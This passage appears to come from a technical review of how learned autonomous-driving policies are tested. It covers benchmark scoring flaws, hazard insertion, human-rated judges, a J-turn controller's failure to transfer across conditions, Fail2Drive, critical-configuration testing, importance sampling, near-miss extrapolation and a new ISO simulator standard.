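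DiffusionDrive, a planner trained on NAVSIM data, shows how a policy can get a good result without reacting to a pedestrian. Its plans covered about half the distance the human drove. At 8 m/s, they hit the pedestrian in 7.6% of cases when the pedestrian was visible and 9.2% when the pedestrian was removed. For AutoVLA, which planned about as far as a human, the rates were 32.1% and 29.8%. A reviewer who measures TTC would correctly call DiffusionDrive's plans safer in these scenes, but that safety could disappear if its developers retrained it to drive at a normal pace.

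The overall EPDMS ranking did not predict which policies did best near pedestrians. Yang and colleagues ranked six policies on all 783 Singapore scenes and again on the 246 with a pedestrian nearby, and the rank correlation was −0.09. AutoVLA dropped from first to fifth. Six policies are too few for a precise estimate, but an authority that relied on the overall ranking could choose a policy that does poorly on streets with many pedestrians.

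### Adding a hazard

*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than FutureRisk, makes the opposite edit, adding a hazard to a scene that had none. Luo, Sun and colleagues made 3,181 edited versions of 850 real nuScenes scenes, some of them edited several times with different hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out or a damaged road surface. They then compared each policy's plans before and after the edit. The recorded human drive is no longer a valid reference for an edited scene, since it may run straight through the new hazard.

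For each edited version they marked a region that the car must not enter and set a required clearance $d_{safe}$. If the planned path enters the region, it scores zero. Otherwise, a path whose smallest distance from the region is *d* scores

$$\min\left(\frac{d}{d_{safe}}, 1\right).$$

A path that keeps half the required distance therefore scores 0.5. The measure gives full credit for either stopping or driving round the hazard, so it does not penalise a correct stop, the problem that led Bulat and colleagues to propose decision accuracy.

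All seven policies did badly, with plans that entered the forbidden region in 78% to 92% of the edited versions. The planner ST-P3 had the best average for clearance, at 21%. Impromptu VLA changed its plans the most, by an average of 2.20 metres compared with 1.57 for ST-P3, but had slightly worse clearance. A policy can change its plan a lot in the wrong direction. DrivoR had the worst result, with 92% of plans entering the region, although it had the highest EPDMS of any camera-based policy on the March 2026 leaderboard.

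Intrusion rates this high are hard to interpret without a baseline, and the main results do not include how often the plans for the unedited images crossed the same regions. If the baseline was also about 80%, the hazards had almost no effect on most policies, but if it was nearly 100%, some policies did react. Flaws in the edited images could also explain the rates, though a manual check accepted 163 of 168 images. The results are good evidence that these policies often fail to plan around an inserted hazard, but they do not show how often the same policies would hit a real hazard.

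### When people judge the driving

Removing or adding a hazard shows whether a policy reacts, but someone still has to decide how much clearance is enough. One option is to use human ratings, as Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) does. It contains 4,021 recordings of rare situations, about 12 hours in all, and scores a plan by its closeness to human-rated trajectories. Song and colleagues explain that the raters provide three reference trajectories with different scores, and that the plan's score depends on the nearest one. They object that there is no public rubric, so it is unclear what separates a 7 from an 8. Closeness also doesn't guarantee safety, because a path half a metre from a good one may hit a parked car.

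Song and colleagues compared trajectories in 1,166 pairs, each consisting of a recorded human drive and an alternative. EPDMS agreed with the human judgement of which trajectory was better in 41.4% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance.

This low figure results largely from the choice of pairs. In 503 of them, the human drive made less progress than the alternative and both were perfect on every other term, so EPDMS necessarily scored the alternative higher. The annotator preferred the human drive in 304 of these pairs, so EPDMS could match the annotator's choice in only 199, or 40%. In the other 663 pairs, one trajectory kept its lane and the other made more progress. The annotator chose the human drive in 92% of them, often because the driver had left the lane briefly to pass a stopped vehicle.

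The test therefore shows that EPDMS is wrong in a recognisable kind of situation, at least in one expert's opinion, but it does not estimate how often EPDMS is wrong in ordinary traffic. *DriveJudge* (2026) reports 56.5% agreement with human preferences for EPDMS in its own comparison, and 70.5% for simple distance from the human path. However, distance from a recorded path did not predict closed-loop driving scores in the study by Wang and colleagues, so a measure can match human preferences without identifying the policies that drive well.

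Song and colleagues also trained a vision-language network to imitate the judgements, and it agreed with them in 76.0% of pairs. A rule that always chose the recorded human drive would have agreed in 78.2%, though the network's input did not identify which trajectory that was. When they swapped the order of the two trajectories, the network gave the same verdict in only 81.8% of pairs. DriveJudge, which adds rule-based calculations to a similar network, reached 82.8% in its own comparison. An acceptance test needs more consistent verdicts, since the order in which a tester enters two trajectories has nothing to do with safety.

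It is also hard to know how much agreement would be good enough. All the test labels in *DriveCritic* come from its main author, and Song and colleagues did not measure agreement between raters. If two experts would agree on 95% of the pairs, an automatic judge that agrees with one of them on 83% is clearly worse than a second expert, but if they would agree on only 80%, it may be as good.

### Errors in the scorer and disagreements about margins

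Some of these faults have technical fixes. Replacing the numerical solver or updating the libraries stops NAVSIM's simulated cars from flying off the road. Wei and colleagues recommend that researchers also publish their library versions, the results of blind policies and the number of faults that the forgiveness rule cancelled. Developers have corrected the rule before, and *DriveFuture* (2026) uses different labels for scores from before and after that correction. Developers could also restrict the rule to scenes in which the simulated human stays close to the recorded path. A tester can add paired scenes to find out whether a policy reacts to pedestrians.

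A simulator can check collisions and departures from the road exactly, but no exact check can determine whether 0.8 metres was enough room for a cyclist. Testers can consult crash data, recorded human driving or raters' opinions, but none is a reliable standard by itself. FutureRisk correctly orders about four in five pairs of simulated drives by whether they ended in a collision, but this does not establish where the limit should be. Recorded drivers are fallible too. In the 503 pairs that differed only in progress, the annotator preferred the faster alternative to the trained human driver's 40% of the time.

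More data would help estimate how often a given margin ends in a crash, but it would not determine how much risk people should accept to save time. The weights in EPDMS already imply an answer, because failing on TTC lowers the score as much as making no progress. An authority that used such a score for approval would have to choose the weights itself, much as it chooses a speed limit.

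## How far a test result holds beyond the runs tested

Even after an authority defines a pass, a test result describes only the runs the tester made. If no run fails, the zero-failure bound supports a conclusion about further runs, but only under the same conditions. A tester with a limited budget can make the pass criterion stricter or spread the runs over more test conditions, and it is not obvious which would reveal more.

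### A turn learned on dry asphalt

Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, measured both effects on a controller for the J-turn, a stunt that could be a last resort when braking can no longer prevent a collision. In a J-turn, the car reverses, spins 180 degrees and continues in the same direction, facing forwards.

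The controller, G-Maneuver, gives a fixed command in each of five phases. It learned when to switch between them, especially the reverse speed at which the car starts to steer and the heading at which it starts to straighten. Its developers had tested it only on dry asphalt from one starting state and reported a success rate of 90.11%.

Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran 1,152 trials in CARLA, one for each combination of four kinds of weather, four waiting times before the start, four reverse speeds, three headings, day or night, and three lengths of run after the turn. The road was otherwise empty. A turn was complete if the heading changed by 170 to 190 degrees while the controller was active, the same tolerance as in development. To pass, the car also had to rotate at no more than 20 degrees per second and slide at an angle of no more than 15 degrees during the last half second.

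The car completed the turn in 215 trials (18.7%), and in 195 of those (16.9% of all trials) it also settled. Requiring the car's trajectory to settle excluded only 20 trials, so almost all of the fall from 90% came from the changed conditions.

Those conditions include the controller's own switching thresholds as well as the road. The trials varied the reverse speed and heading at which the controller switches, so most of them replaced part of what it had learned. Six of the twelve combinations never passed, and the best passed 54 of its 96 trials. No trial passed when the manoeuvre began half a second after the simulator had placed the car, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. Excluding its 24 trials with that start, the best combination passed 54 of 72, or 75%.

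The pass rate was 22.6% in rain and 20.1% in clear or cloudy weather, even though rain cut the friction coefficient from 0.9 to 0.6. Only 4.9% of the trials in fog passed, but the car was already rolling at the start of those trials, so fog may not be the cause of the low pass rate. The study therefore gives good evidence that a result from one setting may not carry over to others, but weak evidence about which road conditions matter.

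The 20 trials are only 1.7% of all trials but 9% of the completed turns. If the same share of completed turns had been unsettled at the reported success rate of 90%, not counting them as passes would have lowered the rate to about 82%. A condition on the trajectory can only remove runs that would otherwise pass, so it can remove the most runs when a policy passes nearly all of them, which is also when someone is likely to consider approving the policy.

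### A looser score that chose the worst setting

The test software's built-in score counted a trial as a success if the car's final heading was within 25 degrees of a full reversal from its starting heading and the simulator reported no collision. This score and the stricter test disagreed on 191 trials, although their totals were not far apart, at 156 and 195 successes. Of the 156 successes under the built-in score, 76 failed the stricter test, mostly because the car had stopped turning at around 158 degrees. Another 115 trials passed the stricter test but failed under the built-in score, 73 of them only because of collision signals that the simulator raised while resetting the scene.

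The best setting by the built-in score was a reverse speed of 18 m/s with a heading threshold of 105 degrees, which had 54.2% success. This setting never passed the stricter test. The car typically turned 158 degrees under control and coasted through the rest after the controller had handed over. A developer who tuned the controller by the built-in score would have chosen a setting that never completes the turn under control. The choice of test therefore mattered too, although it barely changed the overall success rates.

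Running every combination is rarely practical. Chandra Shekar and colleagues therefore replayed a search that needs fewer trials, starting with extreme values and adding trials wherever neighbouring results differ. It found 181 of the 195 passes in 631 trials. Its misses included two settings in which a few trials succeeded among many failures. In a policy that mostly drives well, the isolated results would be failures, and the same search could miss them.

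### Two turns with a real car

The team then drove two J-turns with an instrumented Mini Cooper in an open parking lot and compared the measurements with the simulated trials that had passed.

| Measurement | Real car | Simulation, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Heading change | 179.3° and 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak yaw rate (speed of rotation) | 40 and 128°/s | 150°/s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.6 and 4.9 m/s² | 17.0 m/s² |
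| Peak roll | 2.6° and 1.9° | 0.25° |

The heading change in simulation matched the real car's. Chandra Shekar and colleagues also report a match for sideslip, the angle between where the car points and where it travels, with a peak of 87.6 degrees on the real car and about 85 in simulation. This is weaker evidence because they calculated the real car's sideslip from its heading instead of measuring it. They assumed that the direction of travel stayed constant, which gives any car that spins past 90 degrees a peak sideslip of about 90.

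They count yaw rate as a match after adjusting for speed, because the simulated car moved more than twice as fast as the real one. The match is rough, since peak yaw rate divided by peak speed is about 7 and 23 degrees per metre for the real turns and about 16 for simulated runs under the development conditions.

The simulated car's sideways acceleration and roll did not match the real car's at all. It accelerated sideways at almost twice what a friction coefficient of 0.9 allows, yet rolled about a tenth as much as the real car. Since harder cornering makes a car roll more, the simulated suspension is probably too stiff. A tester could use this simulator to find out whether the car completes the turn, but not whether it would roll over.

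Both real turns were at low speed, where the simulator predicted that the turn could succeed. They cannot show whether the simulator predicts failures correctly, which would be dangerous to test on a real car.

### Changing one thing on a familiar route

G-Maneuver had no traffic to deal with. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) tested how far results hold for policies that drive whole routes. They built 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. One route in each pair has a standard scenario from the policies' training. The other has the same road, starting points and traffic, but one deliberate change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or a parked car at an odd angle.

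For a measure $M$, the relative change, as *BLUE* (2026), a later paper on language-based driving models, writes it out, is

$$100 \times \frac{M_{changed} - M_{standard}}{M_{standard}}.$$

Across seven learned policies, the mean success rate fell by 15 percentage points, from 63% to 48%. The average relative drop was 22.8%.

| Policy | Success rate, standard routes | Success rate, changed routes | Relative change |
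|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TF++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |

PlanT 2.0 ranked first on the standard routes, but on the changed routes TF++ took first place and SimLingo dropped from second to fourth. The driving score fell by only 8.6% on average, so a reader who looked only at that score would have greatly underestimated the problem.

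The average also depends on the mix of changes in the benchmark. For the four strongest policies, Gerstenecker and colleagues took the harmonic mean of the driving score and success rate. This combined score fell by 7.2% when the policy had to brake for something unfamiliar, by 33.6% when it had to steer round something unfamiliar, and by 53.6% when it needed a new kind of behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. A benchmark with more cases of the last kind would have shown a larger average fall. These percentages cannot be used to predict how much worse a policy would do in a new city.

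PlanT 2.0, which receives the true positions of objects, had a perfect combined score of 100 in one roadworks scenario. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign, its score fell to zero. The policy had evidently learned to change lanes for cones, which could not be inferred from its perfect score on the standard scenario. In another scenario, a wall blocked the road, usually with a full-size photograph of a road on it. The scores of all four policies fell from about 100 to zero, including that of TF++, whose laser scanner measures distance directly.

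A rule-based expert with access to true positions still passed 95.3% of the changed routes, so nearly all of them were drivable. But its developers had extended it for these scenarios, so its result doesn't show that rule-based driving is more robust to unexpected situations than learned driving. Gerstenecker and colleagues claim that robustness in CARLA is necessary for robustness on the road, not that it is sufficient.

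### Tests that a safe driver can pass

A harder test is only fair if the car could have passed it. If a van cuts in two metres ahead at high speed, the collision says little about the policy behind. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, proposed critical configuration testing, which uses only situations from which safe driving is possible. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who trained a danger score on pairs of moments.)

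The method starts by measuring what the car can do: how far it needs to stop from each speed, and how long it takes to cover a given distance while accelerating. Suppose the car waits at a yield sign and needs 4 seconds to clear the intersection, and cross traffic may drive at 10 m/s. If $t$ is the time to clear the intersection and $v$ the speed limit on the other road, the car can go safely if the approaching vehicle is at least

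$$v \times t = 10 \times 4 = 40 \text{ metres}$$

away. If the two routes merge, the approaching vehicle also needs room to brake behind the car. With a braking distance of 10 metres, the limit rises to 50. There must also be enough room beyond the intersection for the car to stop behind a stationary vehicle.

The tester then places the approaching vehicle at distances around this limit. The car can safely wait at every distance, so a collision counts against the policy. The tester has the same policy drive the approaching vehicle too, so that the policy isn't faulted for another driver's behavior.

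In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) applied the method to four learned policies and also ran them on four sets of routes for CARLA Leaderboard 1.0. The table gives the policies' driving scores on one of these sets, Longest6, alongside their results in two of the critical situations.

| Policy | Leaderboard score | Changing lanes past a stopped car | Traffic light turning yellow |
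|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 55.8 | Changes lanes, with some collisions | Usually crosses in time |
| Transfuser | 51.2 | Never changes lanes | Always stops |
| LMDrive | 19.5 | Never changes lanes | Clears the intersection too late or turns off its route |
| MILE | 19.3 | Never changes lanes | Usually crosses in time |

On the leaderboard routes, InterFuser, Transfuser and LMDrive had no accidents while merging. In critical configurations, all four policies had accidents both when merging and when giving way at an intersection. The leaderboard rarely creates such close decisions, because it places the surrounding traffic at random and starts it from a standstill.

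The leaderboard also counts accidents regardless of fault. Li and colleagues examined 104 accidents in ordinary traffic and found that other vehicles caused 25 of them. Transfuser came second on the leaderboard even though it caused the most accidents in ordinary traffic.

But the leaderboard revealed faults that the critical tests missed. InterFuser and MILE did well in the critical test where the light had just turned yellow and crossing was possible, but only because they tended to cross regardless of the light. On ordinary routes, they also drove through lights that had been red for some time. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example: if a car passes a green light without having to change its speed, the tester cannot tell whether it is driving carefully or recklessly.

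The original method was meant to require far fewer tests, because testers could assume that a policy that passed the hardest version of a situation would also pass the easier ones. This assumption failed for each of the four learned policies in at least one kind of situation. In one merging test, for example, InterFuser had an accident in one of five runs when a stopped car was 280 metres ahead, but in none when the car was closer, which made the test harder. Of the four conventional autopilots that the group had tested earlier, only Apollo violated the assumption.

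This also weakens the confidence levels in the Michigan driving exam, which depend on a similar assumption. A tester has to check that assumption for each policy by adding easier cases and running them more than once. Repeats matter because CARLA's sensor data vary between runs. In one configuration, five runs of InterFuser produced four different verdicts.

The four policies had top speeds between 14 and 23 km/h. Li and colleagues warn that these low speeds may have masked faults that appear only at higher speeds.

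### Estimating rare crashes with fewer runs

Testing in critical configurations reveals faults but does not show how often they would cause a crash, because the tester chooses situations without regard to how common they are. Importance sampling, the weighting method the Michigan team used in its simulated town, accounts for how common each situation is.

In the earlier example, the simulator makes a dangerous cut-in 1,000 times as frequent, and the true crash rate is two per million encounters. To estimate it to within 20% at 95% confidence, the tester needs about

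$$\left(\frac{1.96}{0.2}\right)^2 \approx 96$$

crashes. That takes 48 million encounters at the natural frequency but only 48,000 in the altered simulator.

The saving applies only to dangers that the tester thought to make more frequent. Suppose the policy also crashes whenever a truck drops its load, which happens once in a million encounters, and the simulator leaves this event at its natural frequency. The true crash rate is then three per million. A test of 48,000 encounters has only about a 5% chance of including a dropped load. Otherwise, the test will report about two crashes per million, a third too low, and nothing in the results will reveal the error. If a truck does drop its load, that single crash adds 21 per million to the estimate, raising it to about 23.

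Choosing which events to make more frequent is difficult when many cars interact. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the surrounding cars to choose. Ordinary trial-and-error learning works badly here because almost every recorded moment is harmless, and the network learns nothing about crashes from it. The researchers removed the harmless moments from the training data and joined up the dangerous ones. The trained cars then drove normally most of the time and made a hostile manoeuvre when it was likely to matter. With the usual correction for the increased frequency of these events, the test needed between 1,000 and 100,000 times fewer miles than ordinary simulation. The researchers demonstrated the method with a real car on test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic.

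The Michigan laps with Autoware continue this work. Other recent methods use language models to turn accident records into scenarios, or generate traffic with diffusion models, which learn to produce realistic examples from recorded driving. These methods can uncover new failures, but to convert those failures into a crash rate, the tester must know how likely each scenario is to occur on the road and how likely the generator is to produce it.

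Surrounding cars trained to defeat one policy may rarely create the situations in which another policy fails. Chandra Shekar and colleagues point out that tests with trained traffic also vary the traffic but not the physical state of the car or the road, which is where G-Maneuver had trouble.

### From near misses to crashes

Extreme value theory can estimate crash frequency from recorded driving, without altering any traffic. It extrapolates from the distribution of near misses to how often an encounter would be close enough to end in contact.

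Take post-encroachment time (PET), the gap between one road user leaving a patch of road and another arriving. The reviewer chooses a low threshold $u$ and records by how much each near miss falls short of it. According to the theory, if the threshold is low enough, the share of near misses with a shortfall greater than $y$ approximately follows

$$\left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

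The scale σ describes how widely the shortfalls spread, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the most extreme ones die out. Contact means a PET of zero, so the shortfall equals the threshold. With $n$ near misses a year, the expected number of crashes is

$$n\left(1 + \frac{\xi u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Suppose an intersection has 1,040 near misses a year with a PET below 1.5 seconds, and σ is 0.3 seconds.

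| Shape ξ | Expected crashes per year |
|---|---|
| 0 (the formula becomes $n e^{-u/\sigma}$) | 7.0 |
| −0.1 | 1.0 |
| −0.2 | 0 |

A small change in the shape can change the predicted number of crashes from seven a year to none. With 100 near misses, or about five weeks of recording, the standard error of the shape would be about 0.09, so a 95% interval around −0.1 would include the shape values in all three rows. The method still needs a lot of data, though far less than counting crashes does.

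Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, checked a related version of the method against crash records. They measured post-encroachment time (PET) at 12 signalised intersections and estimated how often vehicles on crossing paths would collide. At seven of the 12, the estimate fell within the confidence interval calculated from past crashes. The short observation period made the estimates imprecise. Songchitruksa and Tarko concluded from a simulation that three to six weeks of observation would give about the same precision as four years of crash counts. These results are encouraging but give only modest support for the method, and they all concern human drivers.

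Extrapolating from near misses to crashes is valid only if both have the same causes. A driver who misjudges gaps will misjudge some slightly and a few badly, so the slight errors indicate how common the bad ones are. But a policy that mistakes a photograph on a wall for open road may have no near misses before it drives into the wall. It could keep excellent safety margins in ordinary driving, and extrapolating from those margins would predict almost no crashes.

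Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had this sort of case in mind when they doubted that near misses predict accidents. An analyst can partly address the doubt by fitting a separate model to each type of conflict and comparing the predictions with any crashes that occur. GSSM, the learned score for unusual distances, uses a related argument about the most extreme of many encounters, but it scores single encounters and does not give a crash rate.

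### A standard for the simulator

All of these methods except the last depend on a simulator, and the J-turn study found a simulator that reproduced heading correctly but not roll. In November 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published *ISO/PAS 34506:2026*, a specification for deciding whether to trust a simulator. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, it is the first international scheme for qualifying virtual environments in which companies test automated vehicles.

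The scheme assesses a simulator at three levels: how well it performs, how its makers developed it, and how the tester uses it. Use matters because the same simulator can be good enough for one claim but not for another. CARLA's model of the Mini could perhaps support a claim about completing the turn, but it would be a misuse to rule out a rollover with it.

The specification supports the recently adopted UN Regulation 185 on automated driving, which requires manufacturers to combine evidence from simulation, test tracks and roads, and to show that their test environments are credible. Qualification under the ISO scheme can be part of that evidence, but it does not replace the regulation's requirements.

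Daniel Quirke of Wayve, which develops learned driving systems and contributed to the specification, welcomed it and said he looked forward to it covering the latest advances in simulation. This suggests the specification may not yet fully cover learned simulators, such as those that rebuild streets from recorded images. These simulators can make errors that a check of tyre and suspension models would not find, such as rendering a pedestrian so poorly that the policy fails to recognise them.
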